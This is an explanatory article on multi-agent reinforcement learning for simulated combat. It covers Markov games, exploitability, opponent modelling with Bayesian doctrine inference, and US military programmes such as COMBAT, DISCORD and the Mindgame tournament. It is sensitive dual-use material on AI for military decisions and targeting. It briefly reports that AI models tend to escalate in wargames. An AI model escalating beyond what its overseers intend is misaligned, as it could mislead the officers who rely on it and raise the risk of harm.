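# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for exploiting an adversary's tactics in simulated combat, and how far it can be trusted

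## What is multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what is a wargame?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, as teammates, opponents or both. Each agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. A wargame is a simulated armed conflict in which opposing sides make decisions. Military researchers have begun to combine the two by running a computer-simulated battle thousands of times with agents commanding the units, to see whether the agents find a way to beat a particular opponent.

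### Wargames and combat simulations

Professional wargaming dates from 1824, when Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian officer, showed the General Staff a game played on accurate army maps. The players wrote orders, and an umpire moved the pieces, rolled dice for casualties, and kept a unit off the map while the enemy could not see it. The Prussian pieces were blue and the enemy's were red, and armed forces still call the friendly side Blue and the opposing side Red.

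Many modern wargames still consist of people around a table. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes a range from seminar discussions through board games to games where a computer works out the result of each engagement. Wargames also serve different purposes. The largest test a whole planned force, can involve hundreds of participants, and cover logistics and diplomacy as well as fighting. Smaller ones replay part of a plan to examine its critical decisions, or look for tactics that suit a new rifle or an autonomous vehicle. The most tightly controlled games compare a few products before a purchase.

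A computer combat simulation can run without people. Software moves the units, calculates who sees and hits whom, and may command both sides. In Atlatl, a deliberately simple simulation described in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024), a person can play against the software in a web browser, or two programs can fight each other with no display. Definitions of "wargame" vary. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) reserves "wargame" for a largely manual exercise and "simulator" for an automated program that aims at realistic outcomes. Others use "wargame" for any simulated battle with opposing decision-makers, including one that software plays alone, and this wider sense is the useful one for MARL.

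### A small engagement

Suppose a Blue company of tanks and infantry has to take a village on the far side of a river. A bridge leads straight to the village. A ford lies two kilometres upstream, below a wooded ridge. Red has a platoon of infantry and one anti-tank team.

Doctrine is the set of general principles a force is taught to fight by. Red's doctrine might be to hold the front lightly and strike the attacker while it crosses an obstacle. Tactics are the specific actions that follow from doctrine in a given situation. Here, Red's anti-tank team waits on the ridge, fires into the side of the column, and slips back through the trees before Blue's artillery can fire back. On flatter ground, the same doctrine would produce different tactics because there would be no ridge to wait on.

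A course of action is a candidate plan. Blue's staff might draft two, one that rushes the bridge under smoke and one that pins Red down at the bridge with infantry while the tanks use the ford. They then compare each with Red's likely plans, such as placing the anti-tank team on the ridge or in the village. Two plans on each side make four battles to think through. Real staffs face many more combinations than they have time for, which is much of the appeal of having software play them.

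### States, actions and rewards

The simplest version has one learner, a Blue commander, against a Red side that follows a fixed script. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines as

$$M=(S,A,T,R,\gamma,b_0).$$

$S$ is the set of states, each a full description of the battle at one moment, including the position, damage, fuel and ammunition of every unit on both sides. $A$ is the set of actions, such as sending the tanks to the ford. $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ is the reward, $b_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting positions, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. How the tanks reached the ford makes no difference once the state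 records where they are and how much fuel they have left.

The designer of the experiment chooses what counts as an action. Goodman and colleagues contrast two commercial wargames on this point. In one, a player can give orders from second to second. In the other, *Flashpoint Campaigns*, the player gives orders at a few fixed points and then watches 15 to 30 minutes of simulated fighting.

The designer also chooses the reward. In an experiment with OpSim, a military planning simulator, Goecks and colleagues gave the agent 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and took away 1 for losing a friendly one. Damage counted half as much, and at each step the agent lost 0.01 points for every kilometre from the objective. These numbers alone determine how the agent weighs casualties against reaching the objective.

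A policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is the rule by which the agent chooses: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected discounted return, the sum of all rewards with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

$$G=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. With $\gamma=0.9$ it counts for less than 0.003%, so an agent with that setting would have almost no reason to take the long detour by the ford. Goecks and colleagues cite work by Boron and Darken on small simulated engagements, in which the choice of discount factor steered the learned behaviour towards different principles of war, such as massing force.

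Garrido-Merchán points out that, with a single agent, each state has one optimal value and there is always a policy that attains it without randomising. Neither is guaranteed when an opponent can adapt.

### Several agents and a hidden enemy

Now let Red learn as well, and give every unit its own agent. The model becomes a partially observable Markov game, also called a partially observable stochastic game:

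$$(N,S,\{A_i\},T,\{R_i\},\{O_i\},\{Z_i\},\gamma,b_0).$$

$N$ is the set of agents. Each agent $i$ picks an action from its own set $A_i$, and their joint action determines, through $T$, the battle's next state. Each agent has its own reward $R_i$. Agent $i$ receives an observation from the set $O_i$, with probabilities given by $Z_i$, but does not see the state itself.

One reason to use separate agents is that a single learner controlling every unit would have too many combinations of actions to try. The OpSim interface offered twelve basic actions, from "move forward" to "call for fire", so ten units would have $12^{10}$ joint actions, about 62 billion, at every step.

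Agents on the same side usually share a reward. If Red's reward is always the exact negative of Blue's, the game is zero-sum. Much of the theory assumes this, but combat experiments often only approximate it. For example, the policies that Goecks and colleagues selected for evaluation in OpSim had average rewards of 195 for Blue and −317 for Red, which do not sum to zero.

In a wargame, enemy positions are often hidden, which is known as the "fog of war". A ridge that looks empty may hide an anti-tank team, and the right move for the tanks depends on whether it does. The agent can't tell from its current observation alone, so it needs memory. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, note that the optimal policy may depend on the entire history of an agent's actions and observations. They prove that a limited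 window of recent history is enough in one class of games, where agents affect each other's rewards but not each other's states. A firefight falls outside that class because one unit's shot changes another unit's state.

In principle, an agent can keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and update it with every observation. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a sensor that reports which of two rooms holds an object and is right 85% of the time. If the object is the anti-tank team and the rooms are the ridge and the village, then starting from even odds, one report of "ridge" raises the probability that the team is there to 85%, and a second raises it to 97%. This calculation assumes that the object stays still and that the sensor's errors are independent, but a Red team can move between reports or leave a decoy that fools the sensor twice. To update its belief correctly,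 Blue needs to know how Red behaves, so finding a hidden enemy also requires modelling it.

Goodman and colleagues observed in 2020 that exact calculation of this kind is feasible only in toy scenarios. Practical systems instead sample possible enemy positions or use a neural network with a built-in memory. The computer games that Goodman and colleagues compared also leave out some of the fog of war, because a commander in them sees whatever the units see, while a real commander depends on short and selective reports.

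### When everyone is learning at once

An easy way to train an agent in a crowd is to treat all the others as part of the terrain. Assume for simplicity that every agent sees the full state, and write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. The battle as agent $i$ experiences it then follows

$$T_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s).$$

$T_i$ depends on the other agents' policies, $\pi_j$. If those policies stay fixed, so does $T_i$, and agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process. If the other agents are learning, $T_i$ changes even though the simulator does not, which researchers call non-stationarity. Garrido-Merchán states that the shortcut is correct for fixed opponents but incorrect when all the agents are changing during training.

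In the river example, Red might guard the bridge early in training, so Blue learns from thousands of battles that the ford is safe. Red then learns to guard the ford, which makes Blue's estimates out of date. Blue goes back to the bridge, Red follows, and the cycle starts again. Two learners that always take whichever option looks best can repeat this cycle for as long as training continues. Garrido-Merchán shows the same cycle in matching pennies, a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and warns that a flat learning curve in that game indicates cycling, not convergence.

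Teammates also cause non-stationarity. Blue's tank agent, for example, has to adapt to infantry whose behavior is changing too. *XP-MARL* (2024) addresses this problem in teams whose members all share one reward.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Write $U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$ for the expected discounted return of agent $i$ when it follows policy $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. A best response is a policy that scores highest against those particular others. In the notation of *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025),

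$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})=\arg\max_{\pi_i}U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

Exploiting an adversary's tactics means holding Red's policy fixed and searching for a Blue policy that does best against it. Several policies may tie, so the best response is a set.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies $\pi^*$ in which each one is a best response to the rest, $\pi_i^*\in\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}^*)$ for every $i$, so no side gains by changing its own policy alone. If Blue always used the ford, Red would always guard it, and Blue would want to switch. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random, with suitable odds. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

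In a zero-sum game between two sides, every equilibrium gives Blue the same expected return, $v$. The exploitability of a Blue policy is the amount by which it falls short of $v$ against the Red policy best suited to beat it:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_B)=v-\min_{\pi_R}U_B(\pi_B,\pi_R).$$

An equilibrium policy has exploitability zero. The formula treats each side as a single player whose units can coordinate even their random choices. Some papers report a related figure, NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a two-sided zero-sum game, NashConv equals the exploitability of Blue's policy plus that of Red's. In a large simulation nobody can compute the minimum exactly, so researchers train an attacker against the policy and measure the damage it does. This can understate the policy's exploitability, since a better attacker may exist.

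Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. This works when the two sides have interchangeable roles, as in Go. An attacking tank company and a defending anti-tank team have different roles, so experimenters train a separate policy for each side against current or stored versions of the other side's policy.

Self-play is not generally guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. According to Garrido-Merchán, it usually approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. In two-player zero-sum games, however, the policies averaged over training do approach a Nash equilibrium, provided each learner does about as well in the long run as its best fixed choice would have done.

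### How StarCraft II became a stand-in

Training takes a very large number of simulated battles. The agents that Goecks and colleagues trained at the US Army Research Laboratory needed more than 40 million training steps, and their set-up ran 8 million steps, or 12,800 battles, a day. The researchers could not find a simulator that met all their requirements. It had to let other programs control it, run faster than real time and in many copies at once, and allow random variation along with believable terrain, visibility and weapons.

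*StarCraft II*, a commercial science-fiction strategy game, was close enough to adapt because it already had fog of war, mixed unit types, a map editor and an interface that the AI company DeepMind had released for research. DeepMind's AlphaStar had learned to play the full game at the highest competitive level. For a brigade-scale attack called TigerClaw, the Army team turned the game's marines into infantry and its siege tanks into armour and artillery, and replaced the artwork with military map symbols. They scaled weapon ranges from open sources. They estimated damage and toughness, aiming to give both sides a hard fight, so the balance of that battle is partly a design choice.

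Goodman and colleagues judged *StarCraft II* closer to a wargame overall than chess, Go or the old Atari games. They rated the Atari games closer than *StarCraft II* in two respects. The Atari games have more varied scenarios, and they give graded scores, while *StarCraft II* records only a win or a loss.

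## Who has proposed this use, and for what purpose?

The US Army laboratory that adapted *StarCraft II* to simulate a brigade battle also published a direct proposal for using MARL against an enemy's tactics. In it, Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022) reviewed the learning methods then available and asked which could train a team of robots or software agents to break up an opponent's coordination. Other US projects share parts of the idea, though some train an artificial enemy to beat American tactics instead.

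### The Army Research Laboratory's proposal

Asher and colleagues argue that an enemy can hold off their own side's forces, despite having fewer resources, if those forces follow doctrine so closely that their manoeuvres are predictable. They propose exploiting the enemy's predictability in the same way. They use "strategic maneuver" for a team's coordinated effort to overcome an opponent, and "disruption" for anything that inhibits the opponent's own coordination. A team of agents might learn to disrupt simply by training until it can re-plan as fast as the enemy does. Alternatively, the agents could model how the opponent's units act together, and then choose actions that break the pattern.

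In the river example, Red's ambush works only if the anti-tank team fires while Blue's tanks are in the water. If Blue's agents had learned this from earlier battles, they could send one vehicle into the ford as bait, with their guns already aimed at the ridge.

The scenario in the paper is much larger. Red has rocket and missile launchers hidden far behind the front, and uses surveillance to find targets for them deep in Blue's rear. The bombardment pushes Blue's support units back and stretches its supply lines, so its forward troops must fight Red's ground forces at a disadvantage. Blue first uses aircraft to provoke Red's systems into revealing themselves. It then strikes the launchers before they move, while special forces attack Red's supply and command posts. Finally, it sends ground forces through the gap. MARL would help with finding the launchers and positioning Blue's weapons.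 The trained agents would infer the launchers' likely locations from Red's doctrine and what nearby units can see.

Asher and colleagues did not run this scenario. They wrote that nobody had tested specific learning methods in such a complex setting, and that suitable methods might not exist yet.

They also admitted three shortcomings in the methods they reviewed. First, a new situation may offer too little data, and what there is may be noisy or altered by the enemy. Second, computing power is scarce, especially for forces in the field. Third, the algorithms fail to generalise beyond the goals, capabilities and team line-ups used in training.

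The failure to generalise is the most serious of these for a system meant to exploit an opponent. According to Asher and colleagues, none of the methods came with any guarantee once conditions differed from training, and a change in the enemy's behaviour would typically require retraining. An enemy who keeps losing to the same tactic has good reason to change its behaviour, so a more effective system may need retraining sooner.

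Their comparison of fourteen methods suggests how much work remained in 2022. They expected the scenario to involve more than forty agents of different kinds. For six of the eight methods designed for teams, the largest number of agents handled was between 8 and 40. One of the other two had trained with four agents tracking four targets and then worked with 1,000, but tracking is much simpler than fighting an enemy who shoots back. Only three of the fourteen could cope with a change in the number of agents after training, which happens in a battle whenever a unit dies or reinforcements arrive. No one had verified that a policy trained on, say, a ten-hour engagement would keep working for days or weeks.

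One of the more promising candidates was Dyna, a method in which an agent learns partly from experience and partly from practice in its own model of the world. Asher and colleagues suggested giving such an agent a standard attack formation from doctrine as its starting model, then letting it explore departures from the formation that might reduce friendly losses. Dyna was a single-agent method, so somebody would first have to extend it to teams.

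*First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, by Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues including Asher (2021), reviews two decades of earlier attempts and explains why the laboratory preferred learning to hand-written rules. In the early 2000s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, ran a project called RAID to anticipate enemy battle plans and suggest friendly actions. Game-solving algorithms did best in it. But in RAID and related projects, engineers had to do a long and expensive rewrite of the problem for each new weapon or tactic. Reinforcement learning was meant to produce a system that would work out the problem for itself from simulated experience. Such a system still has to be retrained after every change. Retraining is less of a burden than rewriting because a computer does most of the work, but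 the enemy can still change faster than the system.

### A Red force that learns to beat Blue

In DARPA's *Constructive Machine Learning Battles with Adversary Tactics* (COMBAT), researchers also set out to build an AI that plays the adversary, a Red brigade, and adapts to what Blue does. People usually play Red in Army wargames, and they rely on long-established techniques. The AI was supposed to produce several feasible Red courses of action, pick the best and explain its recommendations. Blue's human players would then have to invent new tactics to counter it.

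The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) described the same aims in *COMBAT* (2023). DARPA now lists the programme as complete, but its public summary contains no results, so it is unclear how well the artificial brigade fought or whether any Blue tactics changed because of it.

COMBAT's AI plays Red and learns to exploit Blue's tactics. The damage Red does is a rough measure of how exploitable Blue is. People on the Blue side then fix the weakness and train Red again. In much of the work described as exploiting an adversary's tactics, the AI likewise learns to exploit the army that paid for the software.

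This is a much easier problem than the one Asher and colleagues took on. An army can record its own exercises and ask its own officers whether the simulated Blue force behaves as they would, but it has no such access to a foreign army. A failure would also do less harm, because the fighting is all simulated.

This use still has risks. A learned Red force might win with moves that no real enemy could or would make. Blue might then rearrange its defences against an attack that would never come, and open a real gap elsewhere. Someone who knows the actual opponent still has to review what the artificial one has found. An enemy would also have reason to steal a policy that reliably beats Blue, because it shows how to do so.

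Suppliers now offer the same idea for simulators that armies already own. At the military training conference ITEC in April 2026, the advertised topics of *From scripted to adaptive* (2026) included replacing scripted Red forces with self-learning ones and using software to measure how well Blue's doctrine holds up against them.

### What an error would cost

An agent trained this way could serve as a practice opponent, help a staff compare plans, advise a commander during a battle, or command forces itself. The same trained policy might do all of these, but the uses differ in how much time people have to catch a mistake before someone acts on it.

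Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, argue that AI-generated opponents would expose young officers to more realistic situations and make them more adaptable. They also ask for a doctrinal framework, trained instructors and continuing evaluation. Mistakes do the least harm in training. If the artificial enemy plays badly, an officer may waste an afternoon or, worse, learn a bad habit, such as ignoring a flank that the software never attacks, but an instructor has months to notice.

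A staff comparing plans could get a lot from the technology, but has less room for error. Narayanan and colleagues reported that the Army's analysis of courses of action concentrated on friendly plans and paid little attention to the enemy's objectives and capabilities. Agents could play out many Red replies to each Blue plan. If the Red model is wrong, soldiers could carry out a dangerous plan because it looked safe in simulation. The staff can guard against this by rerunning the simulation with different assumptions about Red, or by asking human players to attack the plan, if it sets aside the time.

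AI is already shortening the planning process. A Pentagon official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026) said that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used generative AI to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months. That example concerns drafting documents, and the official gave no figures on their quality. A staff that drafts faster has to decide how much of the time saved to spend on checking.

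Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through Palantir's data platform, the Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. According to the Washington Examiner, the combined system sifted satellite and surveillance data and suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. These accounts show that commanders will use machine advice in a war, but neither describes MARL or a learned model of Iranian tactics. Human approval protects against a bad suggestion only if the person approving it has the time and information to recognise one, and during operations there may be only minutes to check.

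DARPA has also funded SCEPTER, a tool for battlefield decisions. In Live Science's *DARPA is funding AI to help make battlefield decisions*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher not involved in the project, doubted that learning from past battles would be enough. "Battles rarely repeat," Walsh said, because opponents quickly learn from their mistakes. This objection is strongest for advice given during a battle, when there is no time to retrain the tool.

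When an agent commands directly, its output becomes an action before anyone reviews it. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (*AIR*) programme aims to develop software that flies several aircraft in combat beyond visual range. The developers are to demonstrate it first on crewed F-16s and then transfer it to an uncrewed combat aircraft. The 2022 announcement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022), called for models that use uncertain knowledge to predict the adversary's behaviour and take deception into account. A wrong prediction could send a formation into a trap. These models are similar to the opponent modelling in Asher and colleagues' proposal.

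Research programmes often cover several of these uses. Narayanan and colleagues wanted a system that would produce plans before combat and make suggestions during it, and they envisaged that by 2035 it would also issue detailed commands to robotic forces. Evidence from one use doesn't necessarily apply to another. An agent may give captains good practice in a classroom because it surprises them, but a commander who needs dependable advice might not want to be surprised.

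### The 2026 strategy and Ender's Foundry

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes it as the third AI-acceleration strategy in four years. Hegseth's memorandum created seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

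Another project, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation, and the feedback between simulation, development and operations, so that the United States stays ahead of opponents who use AI. The memorandum describes the project in a single sentence, which does not mention MARL or modelling an enemy's doctrine.

DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026) is a later, more specific plan for a "tactics engine" that combines live sensor data with detailed simulation and keeps adjusting its tactics as conditions change. DARPA says the programme implements Ender's Foundry. The engine is meant to give a commander a range of different strategies instead of one optimal plan, partly because an enemy can predict a single plan more easily. DARPA also wants to prevent the enemy from poisoning the process, a danger that its separate *SABER* programme addresses more broadly.

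DARPA asked for methods including game theory, simplified physical models and control systems that learn during use, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation*. The list does not name reinforcement learning, though bidders could presumably propose it. DISCORD uses live data, so it is closer to advice in battle than to classroom training.

Hegseth ordered the pace-setting projects to give a first demonstration within six months, which meant by 9 July 2026. Companies had to send DARPA their proposals for DISCORD by the same date. The programme is to last 24 months, according to SamSearch's *Disruption Through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* (2026), so it can hardly finish before the middle of 2028. Any demonstration of Ender's Foundry in the summer of 2026 must have relied on other work.

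Hegseth's instructions on risk apply to all of these projects. He counts testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove when they slow experiments and fielding, and he sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. The Department of War also states that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". That position is defensible for a sparring partner, because a flawed version can still be useful and instructors can correct it as they go. It is much harder to defend for software that commands weapons, and the memorandum does not distinguish between the two uses.

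### What is known about China

The memorandum calls military AI a race without naming the other competitors. In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues at the Army laboratory had been more specific, citing credible reports that rivals of the United States, "especially China", were vigorously pursuing AI for command decisions and for "military deduction", meaning wargaming. They gave this as a reason to continue their own research. The passage is good evidence of what US Army researchers believed, but it describes no Chinese system or experiment, so it is a poor basis for judging how far Chinese researchers had got.

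More recent American concern has focused on equipment. The Washington Examiner cites an April 2026 *New York Times* report that autonomous drones in a Chinese military parade had alarmed the Pentagon, which concluded that it was behind. A parade can't show whether the drones' software can learn an opponent's tactics, and neither source establishes that China has a working equivalent of COMBAT or of the system that Asher and colleagues proposed.

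### The Mindgame tournament

The US Marine Corps has chosen to test an AI publicly against human opponents. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play against the AI in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. No results were public as of 5 December.

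The games run on Command Professional Edition, which can simulate engagements from the end of the Second World War to the near future, according to Marine Corps University's *Road to the Commandant's Cup*. The AI comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had earlier developed the poker program Libratus. Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave the company a $10 million contract to investigate how its algorithms could apply to military simulations. Poker is a reasonable place to start because players must act without seeing each other's cards, just as commanders must act without full knowledge of the enemy's position.

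The Marine Corps describes the AI's method as strategic reasoning and computational game theory, so it may not be a MARL system. Such game-theoretic programs typically search for a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium, so they don't need information about the particular opponent. According to the announcement, the AI will also anticipate its opponents and adjust during play. That could mean that it learns its human opponent's habits, or only that it recalculates its plan as the situation changes.

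US officials have asked for something similar in a contract topic for small businesses, reproduced in G2Xchange's *SBIR Topic 12624*. They want software that approximates Nash equilibria in large games with hidden information, learning strategies for Blue and Red together through self-play, without prior assumptions about the adversary's tactics. The most important criterion is beating experienced human red teams, and people must be able to interpret the plans. Two policies learning against each other in a simulator would fit the definition of MARL. The purpose differs from that of Asher and colleagues, whose agents would begin with the enemy's doctrine. Outdated intelligence can't cause errors in software that ignores doctrine, but such software also can't benefit from accurate knowledge of the enemy's habits.

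Mindgame could provide useful evidence because human players will spend four months looking for ways to beat the AI. But wins and losses alone would be hard to interpret, since one side may have better forces in a given scenario. Marine Corps University deals with this in the qualifying rounds of its Commandant's Cup by having each pair of opponents play two games, swapping sides after the first. Doing the same in Mindgame would make its results easier to interpret.

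### Language models in wargames

Harper reports that after each game, Mindgame's players will also be able to discuss their strengths and weaknesses with a large language model that draws on data from the game. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory has developed two other AI tools for wargaming, according to NextGenDefense. GenWar turns simple instructions into the detailed inputs for AFSIM, a military simulator whose scenarios can take specialists months to set up. SAGE plays officials, policymakers or enemy combatants, and can fill every major role in a game. The laboratory is adapting both to run on classified networks with sensitive data about US adversaries, so that they can model enemy behaviour more precisely.

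A language model can propose a plan without first fighting millions of simulated battles, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text. That makes it quick to set up, but it has not practised against its opponent. In a German project on fleets of uncrewed vessels, reported in Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026), tactics from language models usually lost to those of specialised AI agents. In *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, discusses why AI models tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended. Officers who train against such a model could come to expect escalation from a real opponent who intends to hold back.

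## Can an opponent's doctrine be inferred from its actions?

Blue can only infer Red's doctrine from where Red's units move, when they fire and when they pull back. An estimate of another agent's policy, goals or type based on its behaviour is called an opponent model. Some models predict the opponent's next action. Others estimate how likely each known doctrine is, summarise the opponent's behaviour as a set of numbers, or infer its goals. In simulation these methods do better than guessing, though mostly against scripted opponents. The same actions often fit more than one doctrine.

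### Predicting the next action

The crudest opponent model is a tally. Suppose Blue has fought Red ten times at the river, and the anti-tank team was on the ridge in seven battles and in the village in three. Blue adds one imaginary observation of each, so that it never gives a probability of zero to something it just hasn't seen yet. Its estimate for the ridge is then 8/12, or 67%. In general, with $\alpha_j$ imaginary and $h_j$ real observations of action $b_j$,

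$$p(b_j)=\frac{\alpha_j+h_j}{\sum_k(\alpha_k+h_k)}.$$

*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning agent that uses this estimate to choose the action with the best expected return across the opponent's likely moves. In one version, the agent shrinks its counts of the opponent's past moves by a fifth before adding each new observation, so it relies mostly on the last five or so. In the test game, the agent chose between two boxes, one worth 50 points and the other −50. The opponent tracked the agent's choices and put the prize in the box the agent chose less often. An ordinary learner averaged about −20 points, the agent with fading counts about 0, and an agent that modelled the opponent as a learner about 40.

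A tally works badly in a large battle because the same situation hardly ever comes up twice. A neural network can generalise from similar situations. In *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026), a network with a built-in memory predicts an enemy aircraft's intent from its recent positions, speeds and headings. In *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes an explanation after each of the opponent's actions, linking what the opponent might have seen to what it might have believed and then to what it did. The system keeps the explanations that recur and uses them to predict the next action. It outperformed other language-model methods in several games. A person can read its reasoning, although a recurring explanation can still be wrong.

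DARPA's RAID project had tried to predict human opponents two decades earlier. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005, in which five experienced wargamers commanded 20 small teams of insurgents in a simulated city. RAID predicted the insurgents' positions, movements and fire up to 30 minutes ahead. The same Blue commander played each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID's help and once with a staff of four. Blue scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs, and RAID predicted the insurgents' locations more accurately than the staff did.

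Eleven out of 18 is weak evidence that RAID was the better adviser, since a fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 18 tosses about 24% of the time. The result suggests, though, that software could keep up with experienced people at this task. But both sides had complete and accurate information about every unit's location, strength and movement, which no real staff has. DARPA planned to cut the initial information to about a quarter in later phases, and the programme ran until 2008, according to *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015).

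Good predictions over 30 minutes also don't require much understanding of doctrine, because much of their accuracy can come from knowing how fast people walk and which streets are open.

### Choosing from a list of doctrines

If Blue has a list of doctrines that Red might follow, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how well each one explains what Red has done. Game theorists call these candidate doctrines "types", a term that *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) traces to the economist John Harsanyi. In the algorithm that *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019) analyses, the user supplies the list. The agent updates the probability of each type after every action and picks the response with the best expected return across all of them.

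For a doctrine $d$ and observed actions $o_1,\dots,o_n$, the updated probability is

$$P(d\mid o_1,\dots,o_n)=\frac{P(d)\prod_i P(o_i\mid d)}{\sum_{d'}P(d')\prod_i P(o_i\mid d')}.$$

$P(o_i\mid d)$ is the likelihood, the probability of action $o_i$ if Red follows doctrine $d$. The formula assumes that once Blue knows the doctrine, seeing one action doesn't help it predict the next.

Suppose Red might assault, flank or fall back, and Blue considers all three equally likely. Red first advances directly. A flanking force might well do this too, since some of its troops have to keep Blue busy at the front. Then one Red element moves out wide.

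| | Assault | Flank | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of a direct advance | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the advance | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood of a wide move by one element | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Probability after both | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

The last row comes from multiplying the two likelihoods for each doctrine, which gives 0.08, 0.28 and 0.02, and dividing each product by their total, 0.38. The starting probabilities cancel because they are equal. The single wide move changes the probable doctrine from an assault to a flank attack.

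The answer depends heavily on the likelihoods, which somebody has to estimate from past exercises, intelligence reports or judgement. If an assaulting force would send an element wide with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, assault becomes the more likely explanation, at 52% to 45%.

A more serious problem arises when Red's true doctrine is missing from the list. Suppose Red intends to seize some ground, spread out and dig in. It now starts digging in on open ground, which had only a 2% chance of happening under each of the three listed doctrines. The products become 0.0016, 0.0056 and 0.0004. Dividing by their total, 0.0076, gives 0.21, 0.74 and 0.05 again. The probabilities still sum to one because Bayes' rule divides by the total, however small it is. Blue therefore remains 74% confident of a flank attack, even though a flanking force would have only a 2% chance of digging in on open ground.

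Blue can detect this by monitoring the total before the division, which has fallen by a factor of 50. It can also add a catch-all doctrine to the list. If all four entries start equally likely and the catch-all gives each observation a likelihood of 0.3, its probability rises from 19% to 78% when Red starts digging. This is a useful warning, but it depends on the choice of 0.3 and doesn't show what Red will do next.

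Gallego and colleagues met a simpler version of the same problem. Their agent counts how often each model on its list has correctly predicted the opponent. In their experiments, it did not update the counts when every model was wrong, so it ignored the observations that would have shown its list was incomplete. The method worked when the list included the right model. An agent that assumed too sophisticated an opponent failed to exploit a simpler one, but an agent that tracked both possibilities soon gave most of the probability to the correct one.

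An incomplete list of opponent types does not always lead to worse decisions. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* proves that an agent with incorrect types can still be optimal in a certain sense if those types meet a formal condition of equivalence to the true ones. For example, if Blue's best response were the same whether Red was digging in or attacking a flank, confusing the two would not harm Blue's results.

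### Learned summaries of behaviour

Writing a list of doctrines takes expertise, and the list may be wrong. A neural network can instead learn its own summary of an opponent, usually called an embedding. The network takes what the agent has seen and done so far as input and outputs a short list of numbers, $z$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a\mid o,z)$, then depends on both the current observation $o$ and this summary. To make $z$ informative, researchers train the network to predict something about the opponent, such as its next action.

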